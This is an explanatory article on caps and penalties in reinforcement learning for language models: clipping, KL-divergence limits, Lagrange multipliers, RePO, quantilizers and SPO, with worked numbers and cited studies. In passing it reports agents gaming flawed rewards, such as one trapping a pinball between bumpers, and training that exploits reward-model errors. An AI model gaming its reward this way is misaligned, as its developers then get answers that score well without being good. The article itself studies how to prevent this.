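# Hard Caps on Learning Updates as a Safety Measure in AI Training

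## What caps and penalties on learning are

Hard caps and penalties are two ways to limit how much an AI system changes as it learns. They matter most in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers, a scoring program rates them, and a training program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. By this stage, the model has usually learned to predict ordinary text and then to answer questions in the style of worked examples. Reinforcement learning can change the model a great deal, sometimes in ways nobody intended, so developers build limits into the procedure.

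A hard cap is a fixed level that a quantity must not pass, however much reward passing it would bring. A penalty grows with the quantity and lowers the objective, the formula that training maximizes, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. A ten-tonne weight limit on a bridge is a cap, while a toll for every tonne is a penalty, which a haulier will pay if the load is valuable enough.

Developers set such limits because of two concerns. The first is that training maximizes a score, the proxy reward, which only approximates what the designers want, the true utility. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists thin data and the biases of human raters among the reasons the two differ. Developers set many limits in the hope that these errors stay small as long as the model keeps producing the sort of answers they used to fit the scorer. The second concern is statistical: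 the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of it wrote, and those answers become a poorer guide to the current version as the two diverge.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The model in training is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes four answers by sampling one token at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, then scores the answers. For arithmetic, a simple checker can give 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. If one of the four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Developers can already set a limit at this stage through reward clipping, which replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. With a ceiling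 of 10, a reward model's score of 14 counts as 10.

The training program next turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each answer scored than expected. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each answer with the others from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on these methods, gives the full formula. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer is assigned that answer's advantage.

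The program uses the advantages to compute a gradient, which is a list with one number for each of the model's weights. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights so that tokens with positive advantage become more likely and tokens with negative advantage become less likely. If the gradient's length as a vector exceeds a threshold, gradient clipping scales it down to the threshold without changing its direction. For example, with a threshold of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).

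The program then changes the weights by a small multiple of the gradient. It often takes several such steps on the same answers before sampling new ones; Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice. One update is the whole round, from sampling the answers to the last step on them. After the first step, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, and the program corrects for this with the probability ratio. This is the probability of a sampled token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. A token whose probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55 has a ratio of 1.1. Ratio clipping limits how much training can gain by moving this ratio away from 1.

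Two other limits apply beyond the current batch. The program can limit how far the trained model's probabilities drift from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from when reinforcement learning began. If the model works as an agent, running commands or sending messages, a developer can also limit the effects of its actions. This requires an impact measure, a number for how much an action changes the world compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. A crude impact measure for a coding agent would count the files it changed that would otherwise have stayed the same.

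| Limit | How it works | What it restricts | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | Scores beyond a fixed limit count as the limit | The signal | Each answer |
| Gradient clipping | A gradient longer than the threshold shrinks to it | The signal | Each gradient step |
| Ratio clipping | A token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio has moved too far in the rewarded direction | Behaviour, token by token | One update |
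| Limit on divergence from the reference model | A penalty or cap on the distance between the two models' output probabilities | Behaviour, over all answers | The whole run |
| Limit on side effects | A penalty or cap on an impact measure | The consequences of actions | Each action or task |

The third column distinguishes limits on what goes into learning from limits on the resulting model. Reward clipping and gradient clipping are limits of the first kind. They don't determine where the model ends up, because clipped rewards can push it in the same direction at every update, and it can move as far as the number of updates allows. A ceiling on divergence from the reference model limits the result, however large the rewards are. Ratio clipping falls between the two because it removes a learning signal in response to a change in the model's behaviour.

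Clips on a signal also introduce clipping bias, the systematic difference between what a model learns with a clip and what it would learn without one. Suppose one kind of answer always earns a reward of 2, while another earns nothing nine times in ten and 50 on the tenth. Their averages are 2 and 5. A ceiling of 10 on rewards lowers the second average to 1, so training now favours the worse answer. With more data, training reaches this wrong result more reliably. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds the same pattern when clipping is applied to the log-ratios used to estimate divergence. A tight clip reduces the noise in the estimate but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that extra samples do not remove.

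### Measuring how far a model has moved

Take a model that can only answer yes or no. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and after training the model says yes with probability 0.9. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log probability ratio between two distributions, taken under the first of them:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

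With the trained model as P and the reference as Q, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a log-ratio of one nat means a factor of about 2.7. The divergence depends on the order of the two models, and averaging under the reference model instead gives 0.51 nats.

Total variation is a simpler measure. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.4. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write it as half the average of |r − 1|, where r is the probability ratio and the average is over tokens sampled from the older model. The ratios here are 1.8 for yes and 0.2 for no. Both are 0.8 away from 1, and half of 0.8 is 0.4.

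By Pinsker's inequality, the square of total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a low cap on KL also limits total variation. The inequality stops being useful at only 2 nats of KL, where it permits a total variation of 1, the maximum possible.

KL divergence is an average, so a model can keep it low while making some rare outputs much more common. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for this reason, limiting KL divergence does not necessarily limit harm when the reward has extreme errors. A density-ratio cap is stricter because it limits how many times more likely any outcome can become than it was under a base distribution. In the example, a cap of 1.5 would have stopped the probability of "yes" at 0.75. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, without comparing the policy with anything else. It falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats in the example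 as the model settles on "yes".

The log-ratios of the tokens in an answer add up, so a KL divergence of 2 nats over a 500-token answer averages only 0.004 nats per token. A KL figure means little without knowing whether it is per token or for the whole answer.

### When a token's gradient becomes zero

Ratio clipping comes from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed at OpenAI for simulated robots and video games, and that later became standard for language models. GRPO uses the same rule. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, training maximizes

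min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A)

The clip function returns r unchanged if it lies between 1−ε and 1+ε, and otherwise returns the nearer end of that range. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

A token from the right answer might have a positive advantage, A. When its ratio r is 1.1, the clipped and unclipped terms are equal, and training keeps raising the token's probability. At 1.25, the clipped term is smaller. It stays at 1.2A as long as r is above 1.2, so its gradient is zero and the token stops contributing to the update. If changes made for other tokens have instead lowered the ratio to 0.7, the minimum is the unclipped term, 0.7A, and the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

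For a token with negative advantage, training pushes its probability down until the ratio falls below 0.8, where the gradient becomes zero. If the ratio is 1.3, the token has become more likely, and the gradient still pushes its probability down. Qi and colleagues restate the rule as a mask that multiplies each token's contribution by 0 or 1. The mask is 0 if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above the upper limit, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below the lower limit, and 1 otherwise.

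The asymmetry is deliberate, because taking the minimum makes the objective a pessimistic estimate. It ignores changes in the ratio that would make the update look better than the data can support, and counts changes that make it look worse. The rule has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch if the program that samples answers and the program that trains compute the same probabilities, since every ratio then starts at 1. The rule only removes the incentive to push a ratio further; *ppo clipping*, a note on the University of Texas computer science site, explains that it places no hard constraint on the ratio.

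### One update or the whole run

PPO builds on the older idea of a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current policy for data from the current policy to give reliable estimates. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), maximized the estimated improvement subject to a cap on the average KL divergence between the policies before and after an update. According to Schulman and colleagues, the theory behind TRPO supported using a penalty instead. TRPO used a hard cap because no single penalty weight worked well across different problems, or even throughout one problem.

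A trust region limits each update relative to where the last one ended, so small permitted changes compound. If a token's probability grows by a factor of 1.2 in every update, which is the edge of the usual clipping range, a token that starts at 0.0001 reaches about 0.91 after fifty updates without any single update exceeding the limit. Measuring the total change requires a comparison with something fixed, such as the frozen reference model.

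Limiting the size of each update protects the estimates, while limiting the total change protects against errors in the proxy reward, at least if the scorer is more accurate near the reference model. A developer who trusts the reward may therefore want only the per-update limit, and practice has been moving that way. In *Lecture 10* (August 2026), Lambert reports that the makers of GLM-5 removed the penalty for divergence from a reference model to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recent Kimi models have no such penalty either. For an agent that works in a computer terminal, Lambert's own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out.

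The same developers still restrict drift from the model that generated the data. Agents now take twenty or more turns over a task, and parts of one batch can come from different versions of the model. According to Lambert, drift from the data-generating model now breaks training runs much more than drift from the starting point does. Use of the penalty for total drift has declined less in RLHF, where a learned reward model provides the score and training can exploit its errors more easily than a checker's.

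### The same reward under a penalty and under a cap

The effects of a penalty and a cap are easiest to compare using the whole-run limit and an idealized reward. Suppose that the proxy rewards of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a penalty of weight β, training maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

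The best possible policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this result and notes that it has long been known in statistical physics as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. When rewards follow a bell curve of width σ, the multiplication shifts the curve to the right by σ²/β without changing its width. This shift is the gain in reward. The KL divergence between two bell curves of width σ whose centres lie m apart is m²/(2σ²), so a shift of σ²/β gives a drift of σ²/(2β²) nats.

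Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the best policy under a cap of D nats has the same form, except that the cap now determines how strongly the exponential tilts the probabilities. The gain in reward is σ√(2D). Mroueh proves that no policy can gain more than this with D nats, provided extreme rewards are no more common under the reference model than under a normal distribution.

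| σ | Drift with β = 0.5 | Gain with β = 0.5 | Drift with a cap of 2 nats | Gain with a cap of 2 nats | β that would match the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 nats | 0.02 | 2 nats | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2 nats | 2 | 2 nats | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 8 nats | 8 | 2 nats | 4 | 1 |

These distances are easier to judge against a cruder way of raising reward, which is to sample n answers from the reference model and keep the best. With continuous rewards and no ties, this moves the distribution by ln n − (n−1)/n nats. Two nats is about as far as choosing the best of 19 answers would move it, and 8 nats is about as far as choosing the best of roughly 8,100. A model at 0.02 nats has moved much less than it would by choosing the better of two answers.

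For any one reward, a cap and a penalty are interchangeable, because some β reproduces each cap. They differ when the developer has to choose the cap or β before knowing σ, or when σ changes. Some methods adjust β automatically. One version of PPO doubles β when the divergence in an update exceeds its target by more than half, and halves β when the divergence falls below two-thirds of the target. An early RLHF system, which Lambert describes, adjusted β in steps of at most 2% to bring total divergence to a target. With a target of 2 nats, such a controller would settle on the values in the last column, and the penalty would then behave like a cap.

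The reason σ differs determines whether the drift should depend on it. If an engineer doubles every score, σ goes from 1 to 2 but the answers are no better. The drift under the fixed penalty still quadruples, from 2 nats to 8, while the cap yields the same model as before. But σ may also be small because the answers are about equally good, or because the scorer can hardly distinguish them. In that case the penalty leaves the model almost unchanged. Under the cap, training uses the full 2 nats to gain 0.2 of reward, and if those small differences in score are noise, it moves the model as far as a best-of-19 selection would without any gain in true utility.

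Which of these behaviours a developer gets depends on the details of the method, not just its label. The original GRPO has a KL penalty with a fixed weight, but it also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in effect sets σ to 1 for every prompt. In the idealized case above, its drift is then 1/(2β²) whatever the scale of the reward. At β = 0.5, the drift is 2 nats whether a prompt's answers differ greatly in quality or barely at all.

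## The case for hard limits

Some requirements must hold even if meeting them reduces performance. A model that runs on a phone must fit in the phone's memory, and a hospital may refuse any chatbot that gives unsafe advice more often than a stated rate. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that developers should train such systems under an explicit limit. They criticize the common alternative of adding the limited quantity to the training loss with a fixed coefficient, such as the β in a KL penalty. Their three arguments concern whether a suitable coefficient exists, how hard it is to find, and whether anybody notices when it changes.

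### When no coefficient works

In their example, the only choice is a number x between 0 and π/2 (about 1.57). The loss to minimize is cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as x grows. The limited quantity is sin x, which rises from 0 to 1 and must not exceed ε. Because a larger x always lowers the loss, the best permitted choice is the largest x within the limit, x = arcsin(ε). With ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and the loss is about 0.87.

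A penalty with coefficient c replaces the limit with a single sum to minimize:

cos x + c sin x

The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − c sin x, which is negative everywhere between the two ends of the range. The sum is therefore concave, so its minimum is at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the minimum jumps from x = π/2 to x = 0 as c rises past 1.

| c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = 0.52 | Sum at x = 1.57 | What the penalty selects |
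|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | x = 1.57, where sin x is twice the limit |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | x = 1.57, where sin x is twice the limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | A tie between the two ends |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | x = 0, where the loss is as high as it can be |

No coefficient gives the constrained answer, 0.52. The 0.58 in the second row is the Lagrange multiplier for this problem, ε/√(1−ε²), at which the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel at 0.52. In a well-behaved problem, it would be the right coefficient. Here the slopes cancel at the top of the arch, so 0.52 is the worst choice in the range.

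This can happen only if the problem is non-convex. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the Lagrange multiplier recovers the constrained answer when the loss and the limited quantity are both convex, meaning that they curve upwards like a bowl. Every cap on KL divergence had a matching β in the earlier example with normally distributed rewards because average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers and KL divergence is convex in them. But training adjusts a network's weights, and losses are rarely convex in those. The non-convex example proves that a suitable coefficient can fail to exist, but it doesn't show how often this happens with language models. A developer could check for it only by mapping the trade-off around the limit, which amounts to solving the constrained problem.

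### The cost of finding a coefficient

Even where a good coefficient exists, one cannot derive its value from the requirement. A limit of 50% means the same thing on any network, while a coefficient of 0.2 only sets the relative weight of two quantities that may have different units.

Ramirez and colleagues show how many training runs it can take to meet a limit by adjusting a penalty. Their example is a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and may keep at most half of its connections. Penalty coefficients of 0.001 and 1 left 84.5% and 25.3% of the connections active, so they repeatedly tried the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the range that still contained the target. The next four networks kept 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0% and 46.9%. The seventh, with a coefficient of 0.221, kept 50.5%, which was within their tolerance of one percentage point. An earlier study by some of the same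 researchers had met such a target in a single constrained run, and in their own timings a constrained run took 1.6% longer than a penalized one.

Seven eight-minute runs are manageable, but seven reinforcement learning runs on a large language model would be a great burden. The experiment is weaker evidence that missing the target does damage, because all seven networks reached at least 99.96% accuracy on the training data, including the one that had lost three quarters of its connections.

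Accuracy does suffer in Ramirez and colleagues' second test. A simple classifier sorts 400 points into two equal classes and must assign the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients between 0 and 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of those six, the one closest to 70% had 74% accuracy. A method that adjusts the coefficient during training reached 70% with 84% accuracy, and did so for 15 of the 20 settings of its own main parameter.

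That method produced a coefficient of 1.83, which lies between the adjacent grid values of 1 and 2.15. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might well have found it. The test therefore supports their argument about the effort of searching but leaves open whether a suitable fixed coefficient exists.

### How a Lagrange multiplier adapts

The method that found 1.83 is Lagrangian training. It still subtracts a penalty from the objective, or adds one to a loss, but the coefficient, now called a multiplier and written λ, changes in response to the limit. After each step, the training program measures the limited quantity g and updates

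λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − ε))

where η is a step size. Suppose that at most 1% of a chatbot's answers may be unsafe, that λ starts at 0, and that η is 10. If 5% of the first batch is unsafe, λ rises by 10 × 0.04 to 0.4. If the next batch has 3%, it rises to 0.6. Once the rate falls to 0.5%, λ drops to 0.55 and the reward regains some influence. The multiplier stops moving only when the rate is at the limit, or when λ is 0 because the model meets the limit without any pressure. Controllers that adjust β towards a target KL divergence work on the same principle.

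The model can still exceed the limit during training, because the multiplier rises only after a violation, and the multiplier can also overshoot. In the cosine example, the basic update circled the answer or got stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues had to add a term proportional to the current violation, which eases the pressure as soon as the violation shrinks. The damped method found the constrained answer at every level they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but the strength of the damping must also be tuned. They recommend multipliers for large networks mainly because better options are rarely available. If a program can move the model back inside the limit after each step, or build the model so that it cannot leave, the requirement holds throughout training.

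Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) identified another complication when they added multipliers to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They express each limit as the share of answers that may fail a yes-or-no check. If the reward and the failures are combined into one score before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the influence of each part depends on how much it varies within the group. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers are correct and one breaks a rule. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for the rule, so with equal multipliers the rule counts for about half as much as the reward. Changing any multiplier also changes the standard deviation by which every part is divided.

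Girgis and colleagues normalize each part separately before applying the multipliers. On a driving benchmark, a mathematics task and a grid world with lava tiles, their version stayed within its limits better than the alternatives and performed at least as well.

### What a stated level adds

Ramirez and colleagues' third argument would apply even if penalty coefficients were easy to find. An auditor can check whether a finished model meets a limit such as "at most 1% of answers are unsafe", and a developer who wants 2% has to change the number openly. With a penalty, the developer can allow the same increase by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. A team might let a few unsafe answers through for slightly more helpfulness without recording that trade-off.

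This argument is about accountability, and a developer could provide much of that accountability by training with a penalty and refusing to release any model that fails a published test. A developer who trains under a limit still needs the test because, as Ramirez and colleagues concede, a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) combines training under a limit with a test. After training, the model must pass a statistical test of its safety cost, which keeps the probability of returning an unsafe model below a level that the user chooses. The method produced safe models with high probability from three starting models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. It measures safety with a learned model of human preferences, so "safe" and "unsafe" here refer to that model's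 scores.

Ramirez and colleagues also restrict their case to non-negotiable requirements. They accept penalties for soft preferences and for proxy quantities that have no clear threshold. That exception covers some of the most common limits in language model training. A ceiling on unsafe answers has a meaning outside training, but nobody needs a model to stay within 2 nats of its reference model for its own sake. A developer who picks 2 instead of 3 is guessing, much like one who picks the penalty weight β.

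Their criticism also doesn't apply to penalties that start only beyond the limit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) use such a penalty to train a chatbot. They subtract λ × max(0, average cost − limit) from the reward and keep λ fixed. If rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit can add at most R to the reward. Exceeding the limit by more than R/λ brings a penalty greater than R, so the best policy never does this. With rewards from 0 to 10, a λ of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.01.

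A penalty of this kind can approximate a cap as closely as the developer likes, but only if the reward has a known maximum and training finds the best policy. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ in practice and did not use the maximum reward, so the formal bound does not apply to the models they trained. Human raters preferred those models to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons. The models also had a new classifier for harmful text, so the penalty may explain only part of this preference.

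### Limits that hold only on average

Most of these methods limit an average, which can look safe even when many individual answers are unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this safety compensation. Suppose each answer gets a harm score, and a score above 0 means the answer is unsafe. A model that scores −10 on one prompt and 5 on another averages −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though half of its answers are unsafe.

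The cosine example has the same weakness once the choice can be random. Choosing between x = 0 and x = π/2 by coin toss gives an average sine of 0.5, which is at the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, well below the constrained answer's 0.87. Under a limit on the average, this mixture of the extremes that the penalty selected would therefore beat the constrained answer, even though half of the choices would have twice the permitted sine.

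Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each answer's cost with max(0, cost), so very safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and the average then shows the violation. RePO also uses a penalty coefficient that never falls during training. In one test, the starting model's average cost already met the limit, but nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training under the average constraint did not reduce the number of unsafe answers, while training with RePO did. They then compared RePO with Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit on average cost.

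| Starting model | Judge | Safe answers before | After Safe RLHF | After RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 44% | 91% | 96% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 24% | 51% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Cost model | 42% | 77% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GPT-4 | 22% | 46% | 69% |

RePO did better in every row, though the models tested were small even for 2024. It aimed to make every answer safe, but some were unsafe even according to the cost model it trained against. GPT-4, judging a largely different set of prompts, rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. The yes-or-no checks used by Girgis and colleagues also prevent one answer from making up for another's failure, because each answer can only pass or fail. They allow a known share of answers to fail rather than guaranteeing that none will.

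### A cap on harms that nobody can measure

Each method so far needs a measure of the thing to be limited, so it does not help against harms the designers have not thought of. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap for this situation, called the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution D, such as the probabilities that a person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by proxy utility, then samples from the top fraction q, keeping their relative odds under D. With q = 0.01, a trading agent would pick at random from the highest-scoring 1% of the trades a human might make.

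An action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and an action below it gets probability zero. (An action that straddles the boundary gets something in between.) If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is any cost that is never negative, the guarantee takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = E_D[c]/q

If a quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, gives this factor as 10 for the top 10% and 100 for the top 1%. A disaster with a probability of one in a million under the base distribution would therefore have a probability of at most one in 10,000 with q = 0.01. The bound holds whatever the disaster is and however highly the proxy utility rates it.

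Limits on KL divergence don't provide a comparable guarantee. This quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could give the one-in-a-million disaster a probability of about 38%. A KL penalty limits how much more likely an answer can become only if the reward is bounded, and even then the limit is weak. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a penalty coefficient β of 0.5, the best policy can make an answer up to e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

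Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best policy with this protection. Any policy that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as D does will break the guarantee if that action causes all the harm. A policy gets the most proxy utility within this cap by making the highest-scoring actions as likely as the cap allows and dropping the rest, as the quantilizer does. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) contrasts quantilizers with agents that choose the one action with the highest weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. These agents put all their probability on that action, however rare it was in the demonstrations, so the harm they could cause has no bound.

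GreaterWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* classes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But a closely related method, best-of-n sampling, is in common use. It samples n answers from a model and keeps the best one. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n, so its probability of being chosen is at most n times its probability under the original model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this cap to show that selection increases the reward model's error rate in comparing pairs of answers by at most a factor of n. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for a broad class of rewards with frequent extreme values, best-of-n avoids the severe failures that a KL penalty can allow.

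### What the guarantee takes for granted

A quantilizer multiplies the risk already in its base distribution. If one in a hundred of the base actions is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 is 1, which gives no protection. Treating all options alike does not make a base distribution safer. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines quantilizers with a uniform base, among other decision rules, for a tendency to seek power. Human behaviour is a more reassuring base, but it is hard to confirm that disastrous actions are rare enough in it. To be 95% sure that an event is rarer than one in a million, a developer needs about three million independent trials in which it never happens.

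Ordinary actions may also have benefits that the proxy utility omits, and these may be what makes the base distribution acceptable. The guarantee limits harms but doesn't preserve these benefits, so a quantilizer can multiply the harms by 100 and lose the benefits. Carey proves that if the omitted part of the true utility can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

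The factor of 1/q also applies to a single decision. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately at q = 0.01, a disaster that needs a particular pair of actions can become 10,000 times as likely. Suppose another computer records a trading agent's orders, 1 for sell and 0 for buy, and later runs the record as a program. Each order might be only twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet a long series of them could form a harmful program. Likewise, doubling the probability of each token in a 20-token answer makes the answer about a million times as likely. A density-ratio cap therefore has to cover the whole answer or plan, unless the harm of separate decisions adds up, in which case the factor stays at 1/q.

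Carey's 2019 experiments show that a trained system can fall well short of the theorem. He built quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, the quantilizers scored better on the true measure than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward, which learned, for instance, to trap a pinball between two bumpers. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and could only approximate the distribution in the theorem.

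A more basic objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to an ordinary optimizer with limited output. Such an optimizer always picks the best available plan but can only output plans of a fixed length in bits. According to the objection, it needs about log₂(1/q) bits to achieve the same proxy utility as a q-quantilizer, give or take a constant number of bits. The optimizer can match the quantilizer by using a fixed pseudo-random generator to draw a long list of plans from the base distribution. Roughly one plan in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so the optimizer can find one early in the list and needs about log₂(1/q) bits to state its position. A quantilizer can also match the optimizer, because there are only about 2ⁿ plans of n bits. If the base distribution favours short plans, the best of them has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more, and a quantilizer with a slightly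 smaller q will do at least as well. AI safety researchers had long considered restrictions on an AI's output inadequate, so by this argument quantilizers are inadequate too.

The equivalence holds for proxy utility but not for risk. The restricted optimizer outputs the same plan every time, so if that plan is the disaster, the disaster's probability is 1. The quantilizer chooses at random among many plans, which keeps that probability at one in 10,000. The constant also matters, because at q = 0.01 the allowance is only 6.6 bits, far less than it would take to describe the pseudo-random generator. The argument is more damaging for hard tasks, because a smaller q both increases optimization power and weakens the guarantee. If only one plan in a billion under the base distribution would solve the problem, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to find it reliably. At that setting, the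 bound no longer rules out even a disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution.

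## The case for graded penalties

Ratio clipping removes the push on a token once its ratio passes the limit, but nothing brings the ratio back. Because all tokens share the model's weights, updates made for other tokens can still raise that ratio from 1.3 to 1.5 or 5. A graded penalty keeps pulling the ratio back, and pulls harder the further it has moved.

Clipping is also abrupt. A token with a positive advantage contributes its full gradient at a ratio of 1.199 and nothing at 1.201, although the model is almost the same in both cases. Rounding differences between the program that samples answers and the one that trains the model can push a token across the limit.

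### Putting the best point on the boundary

Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces the clip with a quadratic cost. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, training maximizes

rA − (|A|/2ε)(r − 1)²

The slope of this expression is A − |A|(r − 1)/ε, which is zero at r = 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and at r = 1 − ε if it is negative. With ε = 0.2, the expression is highest at ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, the same points where PPO's clip takes effect. Beyond these points the slope changes sign, so training moves the token's ratio back toward them.

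Because the penalty is scaled by |A|, doubling the advantage doubles both the gain and the penalty, so the best ratio stays at 1.2. The main objection to penalties, that a large enough reward outweighs them, therefore doesn't apply to a single token under SPO. Other tokens can still push its ratio past the boundary if their combined gradients are stronger than its own.

Xie and colleagues compared SPO with PPO on six simulated robot tasks. They measured the ratio's average distance from 1 in each batch and recorded the largest value in each run. With seven-layer networks, this value was between 113 and 4,019 under PPO but stayed below 0.2 under SPO, which also earned more reward on all six tasks. With three-layer networks, PPO kept the value below 0.25 on four tasks and earned more reward than SPO on three of those four. Pulling the ratio back toward 1, as SPO does, seems to matter mainly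 where clipping fails to keep it close to 1.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) used the same penalty for language models in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. In one experiment, they ran RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model twice, changing only the clip.

| Test | Before RLHF | With clipping | With the quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, judged by GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
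| The same, corrected for answer length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six tests of general ability | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

Answers grew longer as the reward rose in the model trained with clipping, which explains why correcting for length lowers its win rate so much. The model trained with the quadratic penalty kept a stable answer length and lost less of its earlier ability.

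Some of this benefit may come from smaller updates. The quadratic penalty already halves a token's gradient at a ratio of 1.1, where clipping leaves it unchanged, and the reward rose more slowly with the penalty. Çağatan and colleagues took the clipped version's settings from a standard software package without tuning them, so a tighter clip might have had a similar benefit.

Their mathematics experiments show a similar trade-off. With GRPO, two of the three base models collapsed when training reused each batch of answers eight times, and the third collapsed at sixteen. With the quadratic penalty, none collapsed at eight and two collapsed at sixteen. But two of the three models trained with the penalty did worse than their GRPO counterparts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, partly because they left answers incomplete or switched to the wrong language.

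### Limiting the change in probability

SPO's pull depends on the ratio, which exaggerates changes in the probability of rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, its ratio is 10. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, SPO multiplies the token's gradient by −44, although the model has shifted less than a thousandth of its total probability. Such tokens are common enough to matter. In a sample from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 7.8% of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less when the model produced them.

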